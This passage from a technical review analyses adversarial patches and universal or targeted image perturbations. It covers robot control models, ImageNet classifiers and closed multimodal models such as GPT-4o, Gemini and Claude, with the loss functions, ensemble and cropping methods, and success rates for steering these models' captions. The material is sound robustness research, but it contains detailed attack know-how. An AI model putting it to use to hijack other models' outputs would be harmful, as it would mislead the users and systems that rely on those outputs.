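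*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In a physical test on a model that the attackers treated as a black box, the robot failed every task they tried with the patch in view. Any wrong movement can make a task fail, so this result corresponds to an untargeted attack, although the title suggests a targeted one. The paper also reports a larger gap in performance between simulated and physical attacks, which it attributes to the greater difficulty of transfer between the two settings.

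### Is a patch just a more salient object?

Brown and colleagues explain their results by the way ImageNet classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn which item is most prominent. A patch could exploit this by being far more prominent to the network than any real object. An earlier version of their paper adds that the patch sometimes resembles the target class. On this account, a toaster patch works as an exaggerated toaster, and the network labels the image a toaster even though the banana is still recognisable.

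Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg objected to this explanation in 2018, after inspecting gradients for their own patch, LaVAN. They kept the patch away from the main object and, according to Labarbarie and colleagues, trained it both to lower the probability of the true label and to raise that of the target label. If the patch works by being salient to the network, the largest gradients should be over the patch, so larger gradients elsewhere count against this explanation.

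But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so a patch can determine the label even where its gradient is zero. Suppose the network's score for "toaster" is $\min(a, 10) + b$, where $a$ comes from the patch and $b$ from the rest of the picture. If $a$ is 15, the score responds to slight changes in the rest of the picture but not in the patch. Removing the patch would still lower the score by 10. Covering parts of the picture and measuring how the output changes would test more directly what the network relies on.

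Swin patches trained on the label objective succeeded on only about 1% to 2% of images in most other networks. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that a patch is simply a very prominent toaster, since other networks that recognise toasters should then tend to respond to it too. Labarbarie and colleagues then kept the Swin-T encoder, which computes the features, and trained a new final layer on ImageNet. The new network was as accurate as the old one, but the success rate of patches trained on the label objective and similar objectives dropped by nearly half, while the team's own patches worked almost as well as before. Much of the label-based patches' effectiveness therefore depended on one specific set of final-layer weights.

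The salience account fits the older networks better. Patches trained on EfficientNet or on adversarially trained networks transferred to the older networks at rates around 40%, compared with 2.9% for a real object. The older networks were also the most sensitive to the patch's position. A patch covering 3% of the image reduced their average accuracy to 71.1% when placed in the corners and 61.5% when placed in the centre, compared with 82.0% and 80.7% for ConvNeXt. One strong pattern may more easily change the prediction of a network that relies heavily on the centre of the image.

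Brown and colleagues also predicted that a detector or segmentation model would label a toaster patch as a toaster, and that the patch would not affect how the model interprets the rest of the scene. Labarbarie and colleagues cite a patch by Saha and colleagues (2020) that can make a detector miss a pedestrian when the patch is placed on a stop sign or the road. A patch can therefore affect how a network interprets other parts of an image. But Saha and colleagues designed theirs to do this, so their result doesn't show whether an ordinary toaster patch would.

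## Does faint noise over the whole image do the same?

Faint noise leaves the whole picture visible, so it has to influence the network more than the picture does while changing each pixel only slightly, usually by at most 10 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The universal patterns from 2016 caused errors in networks they weren't made on, but there is much less evidence that one faint pattern can make such networks output a label the attacker chose.

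### Untargeted noise from several networks, 2017

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each of their patterns on a single network. A year later, two teams trained generators against several networks at once. Both generators take random numbers as input, so each output is a universal perturbation.

*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 10. Its loss is $-\log(1-q_c)$, where $q_c$ is the probability the network assigns to its original prediction after the noise is added. A second term rewards the generator when different random inputs lead to different network outputs, which keeps it from producing the same pattern every time.

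One generator was trained on four networks together, and its fooling rates were measured on three others. The table compares these rates, in percentages, with those of generators trained on each of the four networks alone.

| Trained on | CaffeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 81.3 | 55.4 | 47.7 | 60.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 70.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| VGG-16 | 65.6 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 71.3 |
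| ResNet-50 | 63.4 | 52.7 | 66.4 | 61.9 |
| All four | – | – | – | 76.4 |

The means come from a separate table and do not exactly match the rates for individual networks. The largest mismatch is for VGG-16, whose reported mean is 71.3% although its three rates average 64.4%. The ensemble's advantage over the best single surrogate is therefore either 5 or 12 points, depending on the figures used.

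Every held-out network also has a close relative among the four. VGG-19 resembles VGG-16, ResNet-152 resembles ResNet-50, and CaffeNet and VGG-F are small, early designs. The highest rate in each column comes from that relative, and these three rates average 73.6%. The ensemble's average is less than three percentage points higher, so most of its benefit may come from including a relative of every network in the test. The ensemble still helps an attacker who does not know which relative to choose.

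Adding training images did not have the same effect as adding networks. When Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator on ResNet-152 alone, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images raised the fooling rate on ResNet-152 from 61.5% to 91.2%, and the average on three other networks from 39.5% to 67.5%. The gap between the two rates stayed at 22 to 28 points throughout.

In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) also trained a generator on an ensemble, but they tested it on the same three networks, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with ten labels. The error rates were 49.9% for VGG-19, 74.2% for DenseNet and 84.9% for ResNet-101. This shows that one generator can fool several known networks, but gives no evidence about an unseen one. A generator trained on DenseNet alone caused errors on 54.3% of images in VGG-19,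 and one trained on ResNet-101 alone caused errors on 51.4%, so including VGG-19 in the ensemble did not make the attack on it stronger. Training may have lowered the combined loss mainly by fooling the two easier networks, although the differences in VGG-19's error rates are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

### Imposing a label on a known network

A stored pattern can produce a chosen label on the surrogate it was trained on. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), or GAP, describes a generator that turns an input pattern into a universal perturbation, and includes a version of the loss that targets a chosen label. GAP reached a target success rate of 52% on Inception v3. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports an average of 66.6% over ten randomly chosen targets, with a perturbation budget of 10.

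*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) adapts the 2016 algorithm to a chosen label, without using a generator. For each image that does not yet receive the target label, the method takes one gradient step towards that label and keeps the step only if the image then receives it.

They limited the pattern's total size instead of the change to each pixel. Their two limits correspond to root mean square changes of about 7.7 and 10.3 per pixel value, so the overall strength is similar to noise with a budget of 10, but single pixels can change more. With 40,000 training images, the patterns produced the target label on 29% to 74% of new images at the lower limit and 59% to 91% at the higher one. Random patterns of the same size produced it on less than 1%. "Broccoli" was harder to impose than "golf ball" or "stone wall"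 on all three networks.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, used ordinary gradient steps with a loss that works on logits:

$$L = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the target's logit and $\kappa$ is a margin. Once the target's logit exceeds every other label's by $\kappa$ on an image, that image no longer influences the pattern, and the optimiser works on the images that haven't reached the margin. In the version that usually did best, the other labels' logits serve only as a reference, so the optimiser raises the target's logit without trying to lower the others. For VGG-16, this raised the success rate from 79.0% with a plain loss on the target's logit to 82.8%. For VGG-19, it was slightly worse than the plain loss.

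Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, computed universal perturbations without any training photographs. They started from a plain grey image, ran 300 steps with the loss $-z_t$, which just raises the target's logit, and added the resulting pattern to 1,000 photographs. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet labels as targets, success was 65.9% for VGG-16, 22.8% for ResNet-50, 21.8% for DenseNet-121 and 4.7% for Inception v3. With cross-entropy, the usual loss $-\log p_t$, the rates were 20.1%, 9.2%, 8.7% and 2.6%, in the same order. The paper lists one rate per network without naming a separate surrogate, so these appear to be white-box results.

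The table sets out how far each of the three studies tested a single stored pattern.

| Study | Size limit (0–255 scale) | Surrogates, used one at a time | Targets | Success on the surrogate | Success on held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano and Takemoto | root mean square of 7.7 or 10.3 | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 3 | 29–91% | not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 per pixel value | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 | 8, of which 1 for transfer | 50–83% for the transfer target | 0.01–44.5% |
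| Zhao and colleagues | 16 per pixel value, the general limit in the paper | Inception v3, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 | 1,000 | 5–66% | not reported |

None of the three trained one stored pattern on an ensemble and then tried to impose its label on a network outside it.

### The sea lion pattern on other networks

Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier measurement of targeted transfer for universal perturbations. They computed a "sea lion" pattern on each of five networks and tested each pattern on the other four. Each cell below gives the fooling rate, then the target success rate, in percent.

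| Computed on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5 / 49.6 | 54.8 / 0.01 | 60.4 / 0.13 | 58.7 / 0.09 | 47.0 / 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3 / 0.02 | 75.5 / 62.1 | 50.5 / 0.17 | 48.8 / 0.14 | 34.9 / 0.34 |
| VGG-16 | 53.7 / 0.03 | 41.3 / 0.02 | 93.6 / 82.9 | 83.0 / 13.7 | 36.7 / 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 53.7 / 0.02 | 39.8 / 0.02 | 83.4 / 44.5 | 92.5 / 75.6 | 35.4 / 0.01 |
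| ResNet-152 | 54.5 / 0.03 | 42.4 / 0.07 | 55.1 / 1.63 | 55.1 / 1.05 | 80.5 / 70.2 |

The pattern disrupted every network, changing 35% to 60% of predictions even in networks from a different family. But it gave the attacker no useful control over what those networks predicted. Target success averaged 0.2% over the 18 pairs of networks from different families. A blank pattern would get 0.1%, because some of the pictures show real sea lions. Twelve of the 18 rates are below 0.1%, presumably because the noise also made the networks mislabel those pictures.

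The two VGG networks are the exception. The VGG-19 pattern controlled VGG-16 more than three times as often as the VGG-16 pattern controlled VGG-19, so similar design cannot be the only factor.

These patterns were made with a single surrogate and a single target label, without the random transformations that help other attacks transfer. Ensembles greatly improved targeted transfer in the per-image experiments of 2016, so an ensemble might also improve the rates in the table. To match the per-image results, it would have to succeed with one pattern for all images and much less distortion.

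### What better optimisation achieved for single images

Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier targeted attacks did badly partly because researchers stopped them too soon, usually after 20 steps or fewer. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, but targeted ones keep improving for much longer. Cross-entropy also becomes less useful as the attack goes on, because its gradient with respect to the target's logit, $z_t$, shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. With the loss $-z_t$, that gradient is always −1, so the optimiser keeps raising the logit after the surrogate has been fooled.

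They also randomly resized and padded the image at every step, which made more difference than momentum. With a budget of 16, per-image perturbations computed on ResNet-50 alone made DenseNet-121 give the target label on 29% of images after 20 steps and 72.5% after 300, compared with 42.6% after 300 steps with cross-entropy. The success rate on Inception v3 was only 9.4%, so a better loss did not remove the differences between victim models.

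A universal perturbation also has to work on images that have little to do with its target. A "sea lion" pattern has to work on violins and school buses, whereas per-image experiments can use a convenient target for each picture. In another of their per-image tests, success with the logit loss fell from 83.8% when the target was the network's second most likely label to 52.8% when it was the least likely of the 1,000 labels.

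### One generator for each target

Naseer, Khan and colleagues achieved much higher transfer in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) with a generator that takes the image as input. They trained a separate generator for each target label, using 50,000 photographs to perturb and 1,300 of the target class. In their method, TTP, they trained each generator to make the surrogate's outputs on perturbed images resemble its outputs on real images of the target, much as the optimal-transport patch does with features.

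If $P'$ is the distribution of outputs on perturbed images and $Q$ the distribution on target images, the main loss is

$$L = D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q) + D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P')$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and adding both directions makes the loss symmetric. Training applies the same objective to rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the photographs. Another term compares images within each batch, so that perturbed images resemble one another the way real images of the target class do.

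The table shows target success rates averaged over ten targets, with a budget of 16 and almost 50,000 test images per target. A dash marks a network used in training.

| Surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | – | 45.8 | 45.9 | 27.2 | 32.6 |
| Four VGGs | – | 71.4 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 48.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.9 | – | 68.7 | 57.1 | 56.8 |
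| Four DenseNets | 77.0 | – | 88.8 | 83.5 | 81.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 81.6 | – | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| Four ResNets | 90.4 | 94.4 | – | – | 92.6 |

Ensembles added 12 to 26 points, even though each contained networks from only one family. Naseer and colleagues suggest that even related networks rely on different evidence. For "snowmobile", a generator trained on DenseNet-121 emphasised the vehicle's blades, while one trained on DenseNet-169 emphasised the pine trees in the background. Training a generator on both networks should encourage it to include both features. But all the victims in the table are convolutional networks, and adding older convolutional surrogates did little for patches against ConvNeXt and Swin.

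The choice of targets affected the results moderately. With 100 targets instead of ten, the success rate of perturbations trained on ResNet-50 fell by 4 to 9 points, to between 70% and 77%. Results for single targets varied more. On VGG-16, the perturbation trained on four ResNets to produce "hippopotamus" succeeded on 97.8% of images, while the one for "French bulldog" succeeded on 63.3%, no more than when trained on ResNet-50 alone.

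### Why a reusable generator is not a fixed perturbation

The attacker trains a TTP generator once and can then perturb any new image with a single pass through it. The attacker reuses the generator's weights, but the generator produces different noise for each image.

The change to each photograph would differ even if the generator's output did not. The generator produces a whole image, which the method smooths and then limits to within 16 of the original at every pixel. If the smoothed output has the value 130 at one pixel, the change there is +16 for a photograph with the value 100, +5 for one with 125, and −16 for one with 200. Naseer and colleagues also observe that the generator itself adds different patterns to different pictures.

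TTP's success rates therefore cannot replace the missing measurements for fixed noise. A generator that can copy its input could learn to add the same pattern to every image, so in principle it can do whatever a fixed perturbation can, and it may also exploit what is particular to each image. TTP reached 94.4% on DenseNet-121 using noise with a budget of 16 that adapts to each image, and a fixed pattern with the same budget could do far worse.

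GAP also exists in both forms. Its 52% on Inception v3 is for a fixed pattern, but the GAP results Naseer and colleagues use for comparison, such as 71.7% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, are for a generator that adapts to each image.

It is also unclear how much of TTP's advantage over other attacks comes from learning across many images. Naseer and colleagues argue that per-image attacks are weak because they ignore what images of the target class have in common. But when Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with their per-image logit attack, TTP averaged 85.2% and the logit attack 86.4%. TTP did better with one surrogate, and the logit attack did better with four. Much of TTP's earlier advantage may have come from stopping the per-image attacks too soon.

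### Targeted noise from 2022 to 2026

Later work applied the idea of universality to improve noise made for a single image. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) describes SU, which optimises a perturbation on random crops of the image so that it does not depend on any one region. SU needs no extra photographs, but Wang and colleagues found that it overfits its surrogate.

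*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) describes a generator that caused errors in the unseen network about as often as the older TTP, but made it predict the target label much more often.

*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) refines the logit loss, building on a finding that a wider margin between the target and the other labels improves transfer. Earlier ways of widening the margin required the attacker to find the best setting for each new surrogate, which the new method avoids by normalising the logits. The paper reports better per-image results than the plain logit loss. Zhao and colleagues, however, had found that a loss that also suppresses other labels did worse than raising the target alone, so the benefit of a margin seems to depend on how the attacker produces it.

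Most recent results for classifiers thus concern perturbations that depend on the image, including the 2024 experiments with up to 64 surrogates. They also suggest that modern victim models would be hard to fool with stored noise, since even per-image noise from Wang and colleagues' basic ensemble attack could not make the transformer ViT output a chosen label. Huang and colleagues trained stored targeted patterns in 2025, but for CLIP models rather than classifiers with fixed labels.

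### Is the noise a feature and the image a distraction?

Zhang and colleagues reverse the usual description of universal perturbations. In their view, the perturbation contains strong features of the target class, and the photograph acts as noise that the perturbation has to overcome.

Their evidence comes from comparing all of a network's logits, not just the highest. Let $L_a$ be the logits for the photograph alone, $L_b$ those for the perturbation alone, and $L_c$ those for the two added together. They compute the correlation of $L_c$ with each of the others, which is 1 if two lists of logits rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. To check the method, they added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph's logits were the ones more correlated with the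 sum's.

With ordinary random noise, the photograph still largely determines the logits. Even when the noise had a standard deviation of about 25 on the 0–255 scale, the logits for the photograph and the noisy version had a correlation of 0.91. With the "sea lion" pattern, the combined image's logits followed those of the perturbation, and their correlation with the photograph's logits was close to zero. When noise was computed for a single image, its own logits were only weakly related to those of the combined image, as if it formed the target's features only in combination with that image.

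Part of this result follows from the attack's success, because an output that is nearly the same for every photograph cannot depend much on the photograph. The correlation with the perturbation alone is more informative. A pattern could have worked on every photograph without producing a similar output when shown alone, which would have counted against the explanation. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy* adds similar evidence from several networks. Different classifiers often assigned the target label to its perturbations when these were scaled up and shown without a photograph. Its generator adapts each perturbation to the image, but the perturbations still carried the target's features by themselves.

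Results with different training images also fit the explanation. For GoogLeNet, Zhang and colleagues obtained success rates between 58.9% and 60.0% whether they trained the pattern on ImageNet or on one of three other collections, including one of scenes. TTP generators trained on paintings did about as well as those trained on photographs.

But the content of the photographs matters. Patterns that Zhang and colleagues trained on white images or random noise worked less well than those trained on photographs. The grey-image method also did poorly on three of its four networks, despite a larger budget. A photograph contains objects that raise the scores of other labels, and training on photographs seems to make the pattern strong enough to outscore those labels. "Distraction" may therefore be a better word than "noise", although any varied collection provides enough of it.

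The weak transfer of the "sea lion" pattern is harder to explain, because Hirano and Takemoto, and Zhang and colleagues, report that their patterns look somewhat like the target. If the patterns contained the features that networks in general use to recognise a sea lion, other networks should have responded to them. The features may be specific to one network or family, with the visible resemblance incidental. Or other networks may recognise them, but too weakly to override the photograph. Suppose a photograph scores 12 for "beagle" and 2 for "sea lion". A pattern that adds 15 to the "sea lion" score in the surrogate raises it to 17, so the surrogate predicts "sea lion". If the same pattern adds only 6 in the victim, the score reaches 8 and the victim still predicts "beagle".

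The size limit seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and let the pixels take any value, DenseNet-121 classified 84.1% of the images computed on ResNet-50 alone as the target class, and VGG-16 classified 74.2% that way. The images resembled their targets, and with no photograph to overcome and no limit on strength, that resemblance was usually enough for another network to recognize them. But unlimited changes may also produce different features, not just stronger versions of the faint ones.

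A direct test would be to show a held-out network one stored pattern without a photograph, then add the pattern to photographs at increasing strength. If the network gives the pattern alone the target label, the size limit is the main obstacle, and raising it should help. If the network gives some other label however strong the pattern is, the pattern's features are specific to the surrogates, and the attacker needs different ones.

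## Do perturbations trained on open image encoders steer closed multimodal models?

Multimodal models such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude take a picture and a question as input and reply in sentences. They are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the outputs. They have no fixed list of labels to choose a target from, so the attacker needs another way to specify the goal.

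Open multimodal models usually pass the picture through an image encoder, and a language model then writes the answer from the resulting features. The attacker can choose a target picture or a target text, and train one perturbation that moves the features of many photographs towards those of the target:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_i(x_j+\delta),\,v_i\big)\Big]$$

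Here $f_i(x)$ is the feature vector that surrogate encoder $i$ computes for picture $x$, $v_i$ is the same encoder's vector for the target, $n$ is the number of training photographs and $M$ is the number of surrogates. The loss is zero when every perturbed photograph's vector points in the same direction as the target's.

The attacker computes the pattern without using the victim's language model or the user's question. To work on a closed model, the pattern has to change the features produced by an encoder the attacker has never seen, and the language model's answer then has to reflect that change.

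### Chosen texts on unseen CLIP encoders

Huang and colleagues tested the first of these two steps with X-Transfer, their method that draws surrogates from a pool of up to 64 CLIP models. All the victim models were open, but none was in the pool.

CLIP can classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of sentences that each contain one label, such as "an image of a beagle", and picking the closest. For the targeted test, the researchers added the attacker's text to the list of sentences and counted a success whenever the encoder picked it. They used ten target texts and a budget of 12, and averaged the results over nine encoders.

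The table gives percentages for the pool of 64. The untargeted column shows how much of the encoders' original accuracy a different pattern destroyed.

| Test images | Untargeted pattern: accuracy lost | Targeted pattern: success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 89.4 | 98.9 |
| STL-10 | 57.1 | 92.7 |
| Food-101 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 65.0 | 60.4 |
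| ImageNet | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 64.6 | 54.5 |
| Average | 75.6 | 80.4 |

The columns measure different things, so the higher targeted average does not show that imposing a text is easier than causing an error. With ten labels, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so an encoder that falls from 90% accuracy to random guessing loses only 89% of its accuracy.

The ImageNet result is the most comparable to the classifier experiments because the encoder chose among 1,001 options. One stored pattern made unseen encoders choose the attacker's text for 57.2% of photographs, whereas the "sea lion" pattern from 2020 succeeded on 0.2% across network families. X-Transfer had a slightly larger budget, many more surrogates and a different kind of victim, and no experiment has measured the effect of each advantage separately. Increasing the number of surrogates from 16 to 64 raised success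 on ImageNet only from 50.1% to 57.2%, so the surrogates beyond the first 16 explain little of the difference.

The held-out encoders were also fairly similar to the surrogates. OpenAI had trained five of them on an image collection that no surrogate was trained on, but the pool of 64 surrogates included the same architectures. For each of the other four, the pool included an encoder with a similar design and the same training collection.

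A second test used the target text as a search query over 3,900 pictures, one of them perturbed. With the pool of 64, the perturbed picture ranked 167th or 168th on average, compared with about 1,950th if the order were random. The perturbation therefore moved the picture much closer to the text, but other pictures were usually closer still.

### From features to captions in open models

Huang and colleagues also applied their patterns to four open multimodal models that write captions. They measured disruption by the relative fall in CIDEr, a score for how well a caption agrees with human-written ones. They measured control by BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words in the caption and the target text, and is 100 for identical texts. These are the results on MSCOCO photographs of everyday scenes, with the pool of 64.

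| Victim | Untargeted pattern: caption score lost | Targeted pattern: caption score lost | Targeted pattern: BLEU-4 with the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53.3% | 70.7% | 17.8 |
| LLaVA | 29.6% | 45.9% | 14.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 40.2% | 11.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 52.2% | 15.2 |

The targeted patterns damaged the captions more than the untargeted patterns did in three of the four models. Only the last column measures whether the attacker got the chosen text. Its averages of 11 to 18 out of 100 are weak support for the paper's description of the answers as closely matching the target. A few captions that repeat the target almost word for word could produce these averages, as could many that share a phrase with it. A caption that expresses the target's meaning in other words would also score low. The scores varied widely between target texts, with standard deviations of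 7 to 9 points, and the paper gives no BLEU-4 score for unperturbed photographs for comparison.

### One pattern against GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude

In *Make Anything Match Your Target*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested universal perturbations on closed models, using 100 MSCOCO pictures as targets. For each target, they trained one perturbation with a budget of 16 on 20 photographs, using open vision-language encoders, and tested it on 30 other photographs. The training used no output from the closed models, so the attack is zero-query.

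The victim model captioned both the target picture and the perturbed photograph. A GPT model then scored the similarity of the two captions, and any score above 0.3 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image (FOA-Attack), on the photograph it was made for | 93.0 | 85.4 | 18.0 |
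| Lu and colleagues' universal pattern, new photographs | 61.7 | 56.7 | 15.9 |
| Ordinary universal pattern, new photographs | 38.0 | 36.8 | 8.7 |
| Universal pattern with a text as target (UnivIntruder), new photographs | 17.9 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Per-image (FOA-Attack), reused on new photographs | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The ordinary universal pattern combines FOA-Attack, a recent per-image method, with Hirano and Takemoto's objective for targeted universal noise. UnivIntruder is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its target is a text, but the judge compared its results with the caption of a particular picture, which may mention details the text leaves out.

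The last row shows that a perturbation made for one photograph has almost no effect on another. It also gives a rough estimate of how often unrelated captions pass the test by accident, probably no more than about 3% of the time. The main comparison does not include unperturbed photographs, which would measure that rate directly.

Lu and colleagues made three changes to the ordinary method. The first is meant to stabilize the gradient. At each step, per-image attacks of this kind compare a random crop of the photograph with a random crop of the target. With 20 photographs, the choice of photograph also varies, so the gradient changes a great deal from step to step. They therefore average the loss over four random crops of the target, which reduces the variance from the choice of target crop to a quarter. They also add a fifth crop around the region where the encoder's attention is highest.

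The second change concerns the features that the encoder computes for small regions of the photograph. A pattern that has to work on every photograph cannot make all regions resemble the target. The method finds each region's highest cosine similarity to the target's features, $r$, and gives the region the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r/0.2}}$$

A region with a similarity of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a similarity of 0 gets 0.5. Another term keeps low-weight regions close to their original features.

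Third, the researchers start training for each target from the same learned pattern instead of an empty one. To learn this pattern, they train briefly on a batch of targets, move the pattern towards the average of the results, and repeat this over many batches.

The next table adds these changes one at a time and gives success on new photographs.

| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
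|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universal pattern | 38.0 | 36.8 | 8.7 |
| With several crops of the target | 46.7 | 44.7 | 11.3 |
| With the crop at the centre of attention | 51.0 | 48.0 | 11.7 |
| With weights on the regions | 52.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| With the learned starting pattern | 61.7 | 56.7 | 15.0 |

The crops and the starting pattern account for nearly all of the gain, and the weights add at most a point once the crops are in place. (The final result for Claude is 15.9% in the main comparison and 15.0% here.)

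The starting pattern also complicates the claim that 20 photographs are enough. The method learns it using a fresh set of 20 photographs for each target in each batch, so the finished pattern can draw on many more than the last 20. The published algorithm takes the practice targets from the same pool as the final ones. An attacker who knows the targets in advance can legitimately do this, but it leaves open how much the starting pattern helps with a new target. The 52.0% on GPT-4o without the starting pattern is a better estimate of what 20 photographs alone can achieve.

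The researchers compared every version on the same three closed models, with no separate set for choosing the settings. There is little sign that this inflated the results, since they used four crops even though eight reached 64.7% on GPT-4o.

### The similarity threshold and the judge

Suppose the target picture shows a cat asleep on a red sofa, and a perturbed photograph of a beach gets the caption "a cat sitting on the sand". The caption includes the target's cat, but not the sofa or the fact that the cat is asleep. Whether this counts as a success depends on how closely the caption must match the target. Liu and colleagues faced a similar question in 2016, when they had to decide which Clarifai.com labels were close enough to their targets.

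A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. On GPT-4o, the average similarity for new photographs was 0.27, which is below the threshold itself. This average limits how many captions could pass a stricter test. Let $p$ be the share of captions that score at least 0.5. Since 61.7% score above 0.3, the average must be at least

$$0.5\,p + 0.3\,(0.617-p)$$

Setting this equal to 0.27 gives $p = 0.42$, so with a threshold of 0.5 the success rate could be at most about 42%, or 45% if the average was rounded down. Reaching that limit would require every failure to score zero and every other success to score barely above 0.3, so the true figure is probably lower.

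Lu and colleagues also checked the captions for three keywords that describe each target, with similar results. Of GPT-4o's captions for new photographs, 52.0% contained at least one keyword, 34.5% at least two, and 9.9% all three. The pattern often makes GPT-4o mention something from the target but seldom makes it describe the whole scene.

The lenient threshold also makes universal and per-image attacks look more alike than they are. Against GPT-4o, the universal pattern succeeded on 85.5% of the photographs used for training and FOA-Attack on 93.0%. But the average similarity was 0.39 for the universal pattern and 0.57 for FOA-Attack.

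A caption can also mention several things. If GPT-4o described a beach with a faint cat in the sky, the judge might find the caption similar enough to the cat target even though it still mentioned the beach. A classifier's target success rate is stricter in this respect because the target has to outrank every other label. The caption test may be closer to the looser "top ten" measure used for the ImageNet-Patch patches.

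The judge receives only the two captions, so its scores depend on how the victim model words its captions. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure, with GPT-4o as the judge and a threshold of 0.5, to test four older attacks on twelve multimodal models. On eleven of the models, the attacks succeeded on at most 2% of pictures, with average similarities below 0.08. On the twelfth, the open model Gemma 3, they succeeded on 9% to 16%, with averages between 0.22 and 0.27. Four different methods are unlikely to have exploited the same weakness in one model while failing on all the others. Perhaps Gemma's captions resemble one another whatever the picture shows, and part of the measured success on Gemma is unrelated to the attacks. Running the same test on unperturbed pictures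 for each victim would settle this.

### How many photographs the pattern needs

Lu and colleagues varied the number of training photographs, with these success rates on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in that order.

| Training photographs | Success on the same photographs | Success on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0 / 85.0 / 15.0 | 9.0 / 9.0 / 2.3 |
| 5 | 98.0 / 90.0 / 28.0 | 27.0 / 25.0 / 7.7 |
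| 10 | 87.0 / 89.0 / 23.0 | 42.3 / 40.0 / 12.8 |
| 20 | 85.5 / 75.5 / 25.0 | 61.7 / 56.7 / 15.0 |

A pattern trained on two photographs controls GPT-4o almost every time on those two, but rarely on a third. It therefore transfers better to an unseen model than to new images. The reverse was true of the untargeted patterns of 2016, which had far more training images.

Training on more photographs makes the pattern fit each one less closely but work on more new ones. For GPT-4o and Gemini, success on new photographs showed no sign of levelling off at 20 training photographs, so a larger training set might close more of the gap. For Claude, the last doubling of the training set added only about two points, and success was low even on the training photographs, so more photographs alone are unlikely to produce high success rates.

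These figures probably come from fewer than 100 targets. Every success rate on the training photographs is a multiple of 5 percentage points with 2 photographs, 2 points with 5, and 1 point with 10. Ten targets would produce this pattern. For example, ten targets with two photographs each make 20 tests, so each test counts for 5 points. The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini with 20 photographs also appear in the main comparison, so the 61.7% may come from ten targets as well.

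If it does, its standard error is about 3 points when all 300 tests are independent, and about 15 points when success depends entirely on the target. The true value should be in between. With a standard error of 15 points, the 24-point lead over the ordinary universal pattern would be less than two standard errors.

### The gap to per-image attacks, and newer models

The universal pattern worked less often on new photographs than FOA-Attack, which computes a separate perturbation for each photograph. At a threshold of 0.3, the universal pattern's success rate was 31 points lower on GPT-4o, 29 points lower on Gemini 2.0 and 2 points lower on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where neither attack worked often.

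Per-image attacks have since improved. Yuan and colleagues computed perturbations on three CLIP encoders, with the same budget of 16, for 1,000 pairs of photographs and target pictures. Their method focuses on fine differences between regions when comparing features, and smooths the gradient to remove details likely to be specific to the surrogates. The table shows the percentage of pictures with a similarity above 0.5.

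| Victim | FOA-Attack | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.3 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.9 | 50.8 |

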